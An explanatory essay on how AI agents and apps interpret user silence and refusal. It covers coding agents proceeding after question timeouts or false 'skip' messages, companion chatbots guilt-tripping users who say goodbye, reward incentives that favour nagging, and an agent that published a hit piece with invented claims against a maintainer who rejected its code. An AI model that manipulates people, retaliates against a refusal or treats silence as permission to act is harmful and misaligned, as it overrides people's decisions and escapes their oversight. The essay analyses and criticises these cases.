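These rules don't settle what a coding agent should do, because its user has already asked it to do the work. A builder who can't reach a client can reasonably choose the screws, since the client has left such details to the builder, but shouldn't treat an unanswered call as permission to knock down a wall. An agent's unanswered question could be about either kind of decision.

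### Claude Code answers its own question

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can interrupt its user in two ways, according to Anthropic's guide for developers who build applications on Claude. It may request permission to do something, such as delete files, or ask a clarifying question and suggest a few answers. In the guide, both kinds of request pause the work until a response arrives.

On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.198 of Claude Code, which waited only 60 seconds for an answer to a clarifying question. If the user didn't reply in that time, the question tool sent the model a message that the user might be away from the keyboard, with an instruction to proceed using its best judgement. The fullest account is nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on the developer Olaf Alders's analysis of the program's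 code.

The screen showed a countdown only for the last 20 seconds. Until then, the question appeared to have no time limit. If a user had answered some parts of a longer question and then stopped, the timer submitted those answers when it ran out and left the model to guess the rest.

The article's title is misleading, because the timer did not answer permission prompts, which Anthropic had kept separate. But some teams turn permission prompts off, or approve certain commands in advance, so an agent can work without interruptions. If such an agent asked whether to deploy a program to the test system or the live one, the question was the only remaining chance for a person to stop the agent.

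Anthropic did not tell users about the timer. According to nocode.tech, none of the 30 entries in the release notes mentioned it, and users could turn it off only through an undocumented setting that they passed on to each other. Anthropic (2026) did list another change that day to how often the agent stops. Some background agents would now publish a draft of their finished code for review instead of asking first.

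Aleksey Nogin reported the timer on 2 July as issue 73125 on GitHub, the site where Anthropic collects bug reports for Claude Code. The report drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. On 3 July Anthropic released version 2.1.200, in which questions no longer continue automatically by default, according to the release notes. Users can choose to turn a timer on.

### Why Anthropic added the timer

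Thariq Shihipar, who built the question tool and made the change, explained it on the forum Hacker News. He had received a lot of feedback that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and colleagues who tried the timer had liked it. He apologized and wrote that the timer should have been optional and listed in the release notes. He had not really intended the question tool to be a safety gate, but he recognized that some users relied on it as one.

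Even users who disliked the timer knew that an agent could lose hours waiting for an answer. Alders replied that he had sometimes left Claude Code on what he hoped would be an hours-long job and come back to find that it had asked a question near the start. Suppose an agent begins an eight-hour job at midnight and, five minutes later, asks which of two file formats to use. If it waits until eight in the morning for an answer, it loses nearly the whole night over a choice its user might have been happy to leave to it.

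In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic said that people dislike it when the agent finishes two of five parts and asks whether to continue. Nearly everyone wants it to continue, so the question is barely worth asking, and continuing without a reply would seldom be a mistake.

The timer applied the same rule to questions where users' answers vary much more. One commenter on Hacker News pointed out that the tool handled requests for authority, requests for missing information and questions of preference, and argued that these should not share a timeout. The file format might be a preference, but the name of the customer's live database is information, and the model can't work it out by judgement if it isn't in the model's files.

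Another commenter thought the new default was right, because current models can make a sensible choice and users can correct it afterwards. Correcting a choice afterwards works for code with a saved earlier version, but not for an email the agent has already sent. A wrong choice early in a long job can also make hours of later work useless.

Other users argued that nobody should depend on a model to ask before acting. A model about to delete the wrong folder may be confident and ask nothing, so protection has to come from limits on what it can access. This is a good argument against relying on questions alone, but it does little to justify ignoring the answer when a model does ask, since the question is a sign that the model was uncertain about the choice.

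### Did silent users consent?

Simmons's conditions give different results for someone at the keyboard and someone who has left.

| Condition | User at the keyboard | User away |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that silence will count | Not for the first 40 seconds | No |
| Has a clear and reasonable time to object | Only 20 seconds with a visible countdown | No |
| Can object easily | Yes, by answering | No |
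| Would not suffer gravely for objecting | Yes | Yes |

The timer was meant for people who were away, but it left them worse off because they had no chance to object to a choice they didn't know about. Users at the keyboard could have answered with a key press, but they had no reason to hurry until the countdown appeared.

Sixty seconds is also too short for many technical questions. One Hacker News user was looking up the answer in documentation on a second monitor, and turned back to find that the agent had continued without an answer. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a developer recounts that he was working alongside the agent and thinking about which approach to take when it chose for him. This happened three times before he found out why. His post is dated 9 July, after Anthropic had changed the default, so he may still have been using an older version.

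An invented example shows how easily a short timer mistakes thinking for absence. Suppose that when a question appears, 30% of users have left for longer than ten minutes and the other 70% are at their desks. If those at their desks take exponentially distributed times to answer, with mean m, the share still thinking after t is 0.7 × exp(−t/m). The share of timeouts that cut off somebody who is present is then

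0.7 × exp(−t/m) / (0.3 + 0.7 × exp(−t/m))

| Timer | Easy questions, mean answer time 40 seconds | Hard questions, mean answer time 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 34% | 63% |
| 5 minutes | 0.1% | 31% |
| 10 minutes | almost 0% | 8% |

When the questions are hard and the timer is 60 seconds, most of the people the program treats as absent are still working on an answer. These are also the questions where the user's answer is likely to matter most. A longer timer fixes much of this, but it doesn't help the 30% who are away and might have strong views about the choice.

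The model received an accurate description of the user's silence and a request to use its own judgement, as a builder might with the screws. The message contained no claim that the user had agreed to anything, so a defender of the timer could argue that it never relied on consent. But users saw a question asking them to choose between two options, which normally implies that their choice will decide the matter. A user who believed this might deliberately leave the question unanswered to pause the job while they thought.

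Simmons's fourth condition concerns harm to a person for objecting, and answering Claude Code's question carried no such penalty. The condition doesn't cover damage the action itself might do. A timer could therefore meet all four conditions and still be a bad way to decide whether to erase a database, because even a small chance that the user had missed the question would be too high.

### Consent in advance

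The version that Anthropic released on 3 July avoids most of these objections. Users can have the agent continue without an answer after a set time, such as 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, or choose "never", which is the default (Tsukuboshi, 2026, *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*). The program reads the setting only from the user's personal configuration, not from a project's shared files, so one team member can't turn the timer on for everyone else.

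A user who sets the timer to five minutes has expressly agreed to a rule about their own silence. The agent then doesn't have to work out whether they consent to each choice, just as the uncle would not have needed a reply if the nephew had agreed beforehand that silence would complete the sale. But how far the agreement extends depends on what the user expected the agent to ask. A user who turned on the timer with file formats in mind has not clearly agreed to let the agent choose between the test system and the live one.

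Tsukuboshi also writes that when time runs out, the program takes whichever option is selected in the question box. The July message had left the choice to the model. If Tsukuboshi is right, the new version works rather like the ticked box on the lottery page. The important difference is that the user has first chosen to let an untouched box count as an answer. He recommends a longer timer, or none, for jobs that involve important decisions.

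Since 6 November, Anthropic has let users set Claude Code to treat a missing answer as a no. Any action that would otherwise wait for permission is denied, and the agent carries on with the rest of the job. The user may lose some useful work, but the agent does not treat their absence as permission.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a similar timer. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, traces it to an optional field that Codex can fill in when it asks a question. If Codex fills it in, the program showing the question may resolve it after the stated time. As long as the field was available, Codex could therefore limit how long it would wait for an answer. Mercer suggests telling Codex to leave the field out. At the end of July, users were still asking OpenAI for a setting to turn the timer off.

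### A skip that nobody made

Users of Cursor, an AI code editor, can press a button to skip the agent's questions. The agent then receives the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". In the spring of 2026, users began to find that agents had received this message when nobody had pressed the button.

*`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* (Baillie, 2026) describes an agent that Baillie had left running overnight. It asked four questions, got the skip message about 44 seconds later and carried on, while the questions stayed on the screen. Baillie then ran eight tests over about 15 hours. In each, he had the agent ask something and waited to see what it received. He never submitted an answer, though he once typed some text.

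| What the agent asked | Delay in first run | Delay in second run |
|---|---|---|
| Four questions, one answer each | 2 h 35 min | 1 h 39 min |
| Two questions, one answer each | 18 min | 2 h 20 min |
| One long question | 21 min | 2 h 19 min |
| Four questions, several answers allowed | 3 h 17 min | 2 h 03 min |

All eight tests ended with the skip message. The delay for the same pair of questions was more than seven times as long in the second run as in the first, so neither a fixed timer nor the number and length of the questions could explain it. Baillie was using the computer when two of the messages arrived, which ruled out the computer going to sleep. Another time, the agent received a skip while he was typing his answer, and the answer he then submitted never reached the agent.

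Cursor's staff confirmed the fault and explained it in the same discussion. While a question is open, the editor keeps a connection to Cursor's servers. If the connection is idle too long, something along the route may close it. Other parts of the editor that wait for a user's decision detect the closure, but the question tool did not. It treated the abandoned question as having an empty answer, which the program converted into the skip message. Connections drop at unpredictable times, which fits the delays in Baillie's tests.

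This probably wasn't the only cause. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, another discussion on Cursor's forum, a staff member told users that the tool had a timeout, which it reported to the model as a skip, and that Cursor had turned it on because it suited most users. In June, staff replied to *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that recent versions no longer had the timeout. The user who had reported the problem tested the latest version available to him and still got the skip message in three situations. In one, he had selected an answer but hadn't pressed the button to continue, so the agent received a skip message even though his choice was visible on the screen.

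Agents acted on these messages. A second user in Baillie's discussion came back to his computer to find the agent's questions still waiting for his answer. The agent had announced that he had skipped them, and it had proceeded with defaults and finished changing his files. Baillie warned that an agent could delete files or run other destructive commands in the same way. He ran his eight tests in one chat with one model, so they show that the false message occurred but not how often it led to damage.

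### Why the model couldn't work it out

A deliberate skip is close to consent, at least for ordinary choices, because the user has seen the question, decided not to answer it and told the agent to continue. A dropped connection is not evidence of any of this. Both produced the same message, so the model could not tell them apart from the wording.

Bayes' rule makes the loss precise. If users deliberately skip a share s of questions, and a share d end in a false skip, then

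P(deliberate | skip message) = s / (s + d)

Suppose that out of 100 questions, users skip 5, and another 10 produce the same skip message because the connection drops. Only a third of the skip messages then come from users who chose to skip, and even a more capable model couldn't tell which ones from the message alone. If the tool had sent a different message when the connection dropped, the model could have told the two apart in all 15 cases.

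The time between the question and the message could have helped distinguish deliberate skips from false ones. Suppose 95% of deliberate skips come within two minutes, but only 5% of false ones do. A skip within two minutes would then be deliberate with probability 4.75 / (4.75 + 0.5), or about 90%, while a later one would be deliberate with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 9.5), or under 3%. The agent would need access to the elapsed time, and it would still have misclassified the overnight case as deliberate because that message came after 44 seconds.

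As a workaround, Baillie gave his agents a standing instruction to record the time before and after each question, ignore any skip message regardless of the time elapsed, ask again in an ordinary chat message and then end their turn. An agent that has ended its turn does nothing until the user writes, so a dropped connection can't start it again. The drawback is that the agent would also ignore a real skip. Cursor's staff called the workaround sensible.

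Claude Code's July timer took away the user's chance to decide, but it sent the model an accurate message about what had happened. Although the message encouraged the model to proceed, the model could in principle have judged that a question was too important to guess at and moved on to another part of the job. Cursor's tool replaced the silence with a decision before the model saw it. These false decisions would also mislead a developer who later used the logs to learn which questions people like to skip.

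Anthropic changed Claude Code on 8 July to guard against a related mistake. When a background task finishes, Claude Code notifies the agent that started it, and these notifications now include a statement that no human input has occurred. Anthropic said it wanted to stop agents from acting on approvals that appear in the session record but that no person gave.

Baillie had asked Cursor for something similar, a separate message for a question that ended without a response. Instead, from version 3.10, Cursor's agent keeps waiting, and the question stays open if the connection drops. At the end of Baillie's discussion, a member of staff explains that the company did not add a separate message because a skip could no longer appear without any action by the user.

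If the fix works, a skip message will again mean that a person pressed the button. The fix also brings back the stalled overnight jobs that led Anthropic to try a timer. An empty answer and a deliberate skip still produce the same message, so any new fault that closes a question early could produce the same false report.

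## What happens when a refusal is treated as a delay?

The coding agents that went ahead without an answer treated silence as permission. A system can also keep sending an offer to people who have already decided against it, because it treats their silence as a delay.

Suppose the calendar assistant repeats its offer to 100 people who have stayed silent. Of these, 80 are refusers. Without any pestering, they would decline on every day within the horizon, but at each request 5% of those still holding out say yes just to stop the messages. The other 20 are deferrers, and each request catches 30% of the remaining ones at a good moment. After n requests, the number of people who have said yes is

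80(1 − 0.95ⁿ) + 20(1 − 0.7ⁿ)

The table rounds each group to whole people.

| Requests | Refusers who gave in | Deferrers who accepted | All acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| 5 | 18 | 17 | 35 |
| 10 | 32 | 19 | 51 |
| 20 | 51 | 20 | 71 |

At first, most acceptances come from deferrers. From the third request on, most new acceptances come from refusers, and at the tenth, about ten refusers accept for every deferrer who does.

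### Why the system keeps asking

Suppose the developer trains the assistant with reinforcement learning and gives it one point for each person who eventually accepts. Asking once earns 10 points per 100 people and asking ten times earns 51, so training favours asking ten times. The chance that the next request succeeds starts at 10% and falls as the deferrers accept, but it never drops below 5%, because refusers keep giving in at that rate. Another request is therefore worth sending unless it costs the company more than a twentieth of what an acceptance is worth, and a notification costs almost nothing.

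This can happen without the developer intending it, because the assistant gets the same number of points when a refuser gives in as when a deferrer is glad of the reminder. If it lost a point for each refuser who gave in, its total would peak after two requests and be negative after five. But the log contains only the word "accepted", so the developer would have to find out why people accepted before making that correction.

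The log also gives a misleading estimate of how common deferral is. If the system counts every late yes as a former "not now", its estimate will be 51% after ten requests and 71% after twenty, when the true share is 20%. Repeated requests therefore raise the estimate, which then seems to justify more requests. If the developer builds the ten-request estimate into the next version, the new assistant will start with the assumption that half of all silent users are deferring. Callback models can go wrong in the same way if the repeated requests change people's answers.

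### The mistake that leaves no trace

Suppose a more cautious assistant treats the first silence as a final no and stops making offers to all 100 people. It is wrong about 20 of them, but its records will never reveal these mistakes, because people who get no further offers can't accept one. The log will contain 100 predicted refusals and no late acceptances, so the assistant will appear to have been right every time.

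The persistent assistant's mistake leaves some evidence, since people may complain or turn off the feature. To find the cautious assistant's mistake, the developer has to make some offers that the assistant treats as pointless. If it made one more offer to 1,000 of the people it had stopped asking, about 100 would accept, which would disprove the theory that silence always means no. Counting all 100 as deferrers would be too high, because 40 of them would be refusers giving in.

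### "Not Now" or "OK"

Interface researchers call repeated interruptions of this sort nagging. *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (Gray, Kou and colleagues, 2018) sorts 118 examples of manipulative design into five strategies, including nagging, which it defines as a small, possibly recurring diversion from what the user is trying to do.

One of their examples is an Instagram message that asked people to turn on notifications and offered two buttons, "Not Now" and "OK". Both are explicit answers, but neither is a refusal. Someone who never wants notifications has to press the same button as someone who might want them next week. A developer who studied the button presses would find deferrals but no refusals, however many people meant no. A Google message about location data did have a "Disagree" button, but users also had to notice a much smaller "Don't show again" box to stop the message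 from reappearing. Gray and colleagues also describe Uber's app, which urged drivers who tried to stop for the day to keep working towards an arbitrary earnings goal.

Nagging is common, although most counts include any interruption and don't measure how often a prompt returns after the user says no. In *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them* (2020), Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues used 240 popular Android apps for ten minutes each and found nagging in 55% of them. These apps interrupted the user to request permissions, ask for a rating or show adverts. The researchers counted each pop-up only the first time, so if the user dismissed one and it came back five times, it still counted once. *Linguistic Dead-Ends and Alphabet Soup* (2023) reports nagging in 43% of Japanese apps, and its count also includes adverts.

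Hassan and Assal (2026), in *Identifying Deceptive Patterns Across Three Age Groups*, found nagging in 93% of 30 apps. This doesn't show that nagging has become more common since 2020, because their sessions lasted 30 minutes instead of ten, they chose apps for particular age groups, and one researcher carried out all the walkthroughs.

A 2024 sweep by privacy regulators comes closer to measuring pressure on users after an explicit decision. *GPEN sweep finds majority of websites and mobile apps use deceptive design*, published by Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, reports that 35% of the websites and apps repeatedly asked users to reconsider deleting their account.

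People who don't want something may eventually agree to it out of weariness. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) suggests they may also agree because a prompt that keeps returning after they dismiss it can make an optional action look obligatory.

An experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz, which Di Geronimo and colleagues summarize, shows how far pressure after an explicit no can raise acceptance. They offered people a paid data protection plan, and 11% accepted when the question was neutral. When it was mildly slanted, with the choices "Accept (recommended)" and "Other options", 26% accepted. In the most aggressive version, anyone who declined had to read about identity theft and wait ten seconds, and 42% accepted. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 31 of every 42 acceptances in that version would not have happened with the neutral question. Some of those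 people may have found the information persuasive. Still, a company that treated all 42 as customers who wanted the plan would overestimate demand by a factor of nearly four.

### Interviewers who come back

Survey organisations openly treat refusal as a delay, as Instagram's buttons did by design. Voorpostel's *Refusal conversion* (2019) describes the practice of going back to people who declined the first request and trying to convince them to take part. This practice is common in surveys and raises response rates. It differs from sending a second letter to someone who didn't answer the first, because these people have said no.

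A successful conversion is hard to interpret. The person may have meant "not now" when they first refused, because the interviewer called at dinner time. They may have given in, or the second interviewer may have made a different offer, with more money. A conversion rate counts all of these cases, so a survey that converts a quarter of its refusers hasn't shown that a quarter of them were deferring.

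Researchers want these interviews because people who refuse may differ from people who take part. *Estimation of Nonresponse Bias in the European Social Survey* compares converted refusers with people who agreed at once. In some analyses, the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. Where it remained, it was small and did not seriously affect the relationships they were studying. But they warn that the "hard" refusers, who never agreed to take part, may differ from both groups.

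Suppose a survey approaches 1,000 people about politics. 600 take part, and interviewers later convert 100 of the 400 who refused, which raises the response rate from 60% to 70%. If 70% of the first group follow politics closely, 60% of the converts do and 30% of the remaining refusers do, the true figure for all 1,000 people is 57%. The survey would have reported 70% without the converts, and it reports 69% with them. The estimate barely changes because the converts resemble the willing participants more than they resemble the remaining refusers.

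It isn't clear whether conversion is worthwhile over time either. *Short-term and long-term effectiveness of refusal conversion* notes that earlier studies looked mainly at one-off surveys. Little is known, it says, about the effects of conversion in surveys that return to the same people, where a household that agreed reluctantly one year has to agree again the next.

The ethical objection is that taking part is voluntary, and the person has already used their right to say no. An interviewer who returns is treating that answer as provisional and trying to change it. Survey researchers can reply that people often refuse at the door for reasons specific to that moment, and that a survey missing a large part of the public may mislead everyone who relies on it. This seems a fair defence of one more polite visit, at which refusing is as easy as it was the first time, but a poor defence of continuing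 until the person gives in. A company that wants people to turn on notifications can't use the public interest argument.

### When another request helps

An assistant that stops after one request also misses people who would have welcomed the offer. In the example, the first request reaches only 6 of the 20 deferrers, which leaves out 14. A second request brings the total to 10, and a third brings it to 13.

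Some people need a reminder because they never decided to refuse. Many of the students who had no deadline for the $5 questionnaire probably never got around to it. It would also be odd to call the virtual pet's third prompt to the desk worker harassment.

Whether persistence does more good than harm depends on the mix of people. Suppose the proportions in the example are reversed, with 80 deferrers and 20 refusers. Three requests now produce about 53 acceptances from deferrers and 3 from refusers, compared with 13 and 11 before. The assistant behaves the same way in both cases, and it can learn little from the first silence about which population it is dealing with.

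An assistant has better grounds for sending a reminder if the person has already agreed to something. A user who told the assistant on Monday to rearrange the week, and then left its final question unanswered, has probably forgotten or been busy. Someone who replied "ask me on Friday" has explicitly deferred and chosen the date. After a plain "no", the possibility of forgetting hardly justifies a reminder, since the person saw the offer and answered it.

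### Chatbots that write first

In 2025 Meta was testing chatbots that send people unprompted messages based on earlier conversations. According to guidelines quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, which credits Business Insider for the story, the project should help "improve re-engagement and user retention". A chatbot trained on that goal alone would have the same incentive as the calendar assistant that earns a point for every eventual yes.

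Meta reportedly set a limit that works against this incentive. According to DIGITIMES and The Decoder, a chatbot could send only one follow-up, and only to someone who had messaged it about five or more times within 14 days. If the person didn't respond, the chatbot would stop.

The chatbot can apply this rule to silence without knowing what the silence means. In the example, one follow-up would bring back 6 deferrers and 4 refusers, and the chatbot would leave the other 90 people alone. Fourteen of those 90 would have welcomed a later message, but they know the chatbot exists and can open the app whenever they like. They therefore lose much less than someone with a crowded calendar who never hears about an offer again.

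A program needs a separate rule for explicit refusals. If it checks only for a response, it would count a reply of "stop messaging me" to the follow-up as successful re-engagement.

### Pressure after a goodbye

Some people say goodbye before they leave a companion app. The goodbye is an explicit refusal of more conversation now, even if they plan to return tomorrow. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* tested how six popular apps respond to it. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user in 200 conversations per app. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a scripted goodbye.

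In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye contained emotional manipulation, such as trying to make the person feel guilty for leaving so soon. The rate ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing and run as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 people, who each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4 and then sent a goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies at random. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

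| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Plea not to leave | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

All five kinds of pressure kept people longer than the ordinary farewell did. Enjoyment didn't explain the difference. The hint worked by making people curious, and anger partly explained why people wrote more messages after every kind of pressure.

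The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, 50 for each kind of pressure. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one offered to come back after 8 p.m. A system rewarded for each extra message would count "I really do have to go" as a success and learn to provoke more replies like it.

Some of these tactics may drive customers away, but the one that kept people longest seemed not to. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea and 74 after the grabbed arm. After the hint, which had kept people longest, it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply. A system trained to produce long chats without losing customers would therefore probably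 learn to use the hint. However, the participants only imagined using the app, and someone who heard about "one more thing" every night might get tired of it.

### A maintainer says no

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he closed a code change proposed by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. Mossdorf reports in *WTF* that Shambaugh gave his reason in writing, so the agent had received an explicit refusal.

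Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent looked through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The post also presented invented details as fact. The agent then responded to the closure of its proposal with a link to the post, according to Willison (2026) in a short commentary also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. It later apologised but kept proposing changes to other projects.

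Shambaugh's refusal came with a condition that a person who understood the change could have met by taking responsibility for the code. That would have been a new offer. The agent instead left the offer as it was and made refusing more unpleasant. If Shambaugh had then approved the code to get the post taken down, the project's records would have shown an ordinary delayed acceptance, much like the acceptances from people who first refused the calendar assistant and then gave in.

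The agent's instructions offer a simpler explanation for this behaviour than rewards for getting code accepted, and there is no sign that it learned the behaviour from such rewards. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces a later post in which Shambaugh describes hearing from the agent's anonymous operator. The file that defined the agent's personality contained the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction to push back when necessary. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they usually told the agent to deal with comments on its proposals itself when it reported them. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had been added.

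Nobody can check the operator's story. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. Even in the most likely case, a person set up an agent to argue with people who turned it down and then mostly stopped watching it.

In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that a model in one of its tests had pressured another software maintainer to approve code, though not necessarily to reverse a refusal.

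## When should a system wait, ask again or stop?

A developer rarely learns what a particular silence means, but the assistant still has to choose whether to go ahead with the proposal, leave the offer open and wait, ask again, or drop the matter. The best choice depends on how likely it is that the person deferred rather than refused, and how much harm each mistake would do.

### Comparing the four actions

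Suppose the user has not answered the calendar offer for ten days. The invented scores below measure how much better or worse off each action leaves the user, compared with leaving the offer on the screen and saying nothing more. A reminder gains 10 points on average if the user has deferred and loses 2 if they have refused. Withdrawing the offer loses 4 points if they have deferred, because they might have come back to it, and gains half a point if they have refused, because it removes clutter. Moving the meetings anyway gives a user who deferred a tidier calendar at a time they didn't choose, and does real harm to a user who refused.

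| Action | Person has deferred | Person has refused | Average if chance of deferral is 5% | Average if chance of deferral is 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the offer open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask again | +10 | −2 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
| Drop the matter | −4 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Move the meetings anyway | +5 | −20 | −18.8 | −14.8 |

If p is the chance of deferral, asking again is better than waiting when

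10p − 2(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above one in six, or about 17%. The 5% and 21% are the chances calculated earlier for users who have been silent for ten days, with mean delays of 5 and 20 days. The assistant should therefore stop in the first case and ask once more in the second. Between about 11% and 17%, it does best to leave the offer open.

The system should send only one reminder. Suppose half of the people who are deferring would answer it and none of those who are refusing would. If a person doesn't reply to the reminder, the chance that they are deferring falls from 21% to about 12%, and another reminder is no longer worth sending.

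The 10 points must measure only the added benefit of a reminder over waiting. People who usually answer within a week don't gain much from a reminder. If it were worth only 3 points to them, the threshold would rise to 40%.

A reminder also interrupts people, whether or not they want the offer. If each interruption subtracts another half point, the threshold rises to about 21%, and a reminder to the slower group has a net value of about zero. If the person is busy and the interruption subtracts a full point, the threshold is 25%, so the assistant should wait for a quieter time to send the reminder.

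For a company that counts only acceptances, the threshold is close to zero, which is why it keeps asking.

### Acting without an answer

If the person will answer eventually, acting now beats waiting only when

chance of being wrong × harm if wrong < cost of waiting

Suppose waiting a day does 1 point of harm. If the user can put the meetings back with a few clicks, a wrong move might do 5 points of harm, so the assistant must be more than 80% sure that the user would say yes now before it acts. If the move would cancel a client meeting that nobody can rearrange, the harm might be 200 points, and the assistant must be more than 99.5% sure. In the original calendar example, 12.5% of the silent users would have accepted at that moment, which is below both thresholds.

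It is also hard to show that an assistant has reached 99.5% accuracy. A developer would need about 600 correct guesses in a row, all in similar cases, to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1 in 200. Getting an answer from the user is usually much easier. When an action can be undone, mistakes leave some evidence, because the user may move the meetings back.

This calculation shows only whether acting is a good bet, not whether the user has consented.

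Waiting can also waste a lot of time, as when a coding agent stalls overnight. Suppose an agent asks which of two file formats to use. It would guess wrong half the time, and a wrong guess wastes 200 minutes of work, so an answer saves 100 minutes on average. Each extra minute of waiting delays the work by a minute, so the agent should wait as long as the chance of an answer in the next minute is above 1%.

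Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 70% of users are at their desks and take three minutes on average to answer a hard question, while the other 30% have gone for the night. After five minutes of silence, the chance of an answer in the next minute is about 9%. It falls to about 2% after ten minutes and below 1% after about 13. The agent should then turn to work that doesn't depend on the format or, if there is none, pick a format and record the choice. If a wrong guess would erase a customer's database, the agent should keep waiting, even overnight, because an answer is worth much more.

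### How browsers limit repeated requests

Browser makers have years of experience with unanswered requests, because websites often ask to send notifications or learn a visitor's location. gHacks' *Google is making permission prompts in Chrome less annoying* reported in 2022 that users ignored or dismissed an average of 85% of these prompts.

Chrome once let a site ask for a permission again after every dismissal, often as soon as the user refreshed the page. Ng (2017) proposed a limit in *Intent to Implement And Ship*, and Chrome adopted it that summer. After the third dismissal, Chrome blocks the site for a week from requesting that permission. The site may then ask again, but one more dismissal renews the block. Users who change their minds can grant the permission in the settings.

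Ng supported the proposal with data from Chrome. Over 95% of the prompts that people eventually allowed or blocked had fewer than three earlier dismissals. Over 25% of the prompts that people dismissed had three or more. A limit of three dismissals should therefore avoid many interruptions while preventing few decisions.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because few people ever reach a fourth request, so few decisions would happen there even if people were as willing as before. The share of fourth requests that people allowed would better show how likely a fourth request is to fail.

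Chrome has also limited requests that people ignore. In a later revision of a test from Chromium (2016), the open-source project behind Chrome, the block starts after three dismissals or four ignored requests. The test checks that the block is still active after five days and has ended after eight days and an hour. Chromium's newer code still counts dismissals and ignored requests separately, and has different limits for less conspicuous prompts. Allowing one more ignored request than dismissals makes sense, since someone who closes a prompt has at least noticed that something was there.

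These quieter prompts replace the usual pop-up with a small label in the address bar. *Don’t Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier test of them with 40 million Chrome users. The average denial rate fell by 22.5% on desktop and 30% on Android, while the grant rate fell by only 3.7% on desktop and 5% on Android.

At first, Chrome made permission prompts quieter for anyone who had denied three in a row within 28 days. It later replaced this rule with a model that predicts whether a user will grant a request. The model uses the user's recent responses to prompts, the kind of permission, and whether they clicked or typed just before the request. It applies only to users who have seen at least four ordinary prompts in the past 28 days.

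Harbach and colleagues evaluated the model on over 20 million prompts from June 2023. Users granted only 1% of the requests that it had made quieter. That figure may overstate the model's accuracy, because people can't grant a request they haven't noticed. In a survey of 13,109 users who had just received a quiet prompt, 51% said they had not noticed it. In the half of the survey about the site's request, 61% said they were less than moderately likely to allow it, so a large minority might have allowed it. Only 1.3% of the people invited took part, so the sample may be unusual. Still, some of the people who didn't respond to a quiet prompt would probably have said yes to a more visible one.

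Among respondents, 84% found the quieter prompts at least moderately helpful, and 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about them. The most common reason people gave for their unease was wanting more control. A quiet prompt stays available in the address bar, so anyone who wants the notifications can still turn them on.

According to Google's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*, users interact with less than 1% of notifications. Chrome now withdraws a site's notification permission if the site sends many notifications and the user rarely responds, and it tells the user when it does. Android Authority (2026) reports that Chrome can also withdraw permission from sites the user hasn't visited recently. Some people surely read notifications without clicking on them, so Chrome will sometimes withdraw permission they wanted to keep, but they can easily restore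 it.

### Letting people choose "not now" or "never"

Better response buttons can give a system information that no model could infer from silence. Suppose an offer reaches 80 refusers and 20 deferrers, and the only way to decline is "Not now". Everyone presses it, so as far as the assistant can tell, each person has a 20% chance of being a deferrer. Because this is above the one-in-six threshold, the assistant sends everyone a reminder, including the 80 refusers.

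Now add a "Never" button. Suppose 70% of the refusers press it, and so do 10% of the deferrers, perhaps in a hurry.

| Button pressed | Refusers | Deferrers | Chance of deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not now | 24 | 18 | 43% |
| Never | 56 | 2 | 3% |

The assistant can now send reminders only to the 42 people who pressed "Not now". Under the earlier scoring, this raises the benefit to users from 40 points to 132, even though some people pressed the wrong button.

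Google's *One-time permissions in Chrome* explains that before version 116, Chrome's permission prompts let users choose "Allow" or "Block", both permanent. Users could also close the prompt, and the site could then ask again at most three times. The newer prompt separates a temporary yes from a permanent one by offering "Allow this time", "Allow on every visit" and "Don't allow". But people who want to decide later still have to close the prompt, as do people who just want it off the screen.

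A date, such as "ask me on Friday", is more useful than a "Not now" button because the system doesn't have to estimate how long to wait. But some people will pick a date just to get rid of the question, so the system should ask only once more. If they don't respond on Friday, it shouldn't start a new series of reminders.

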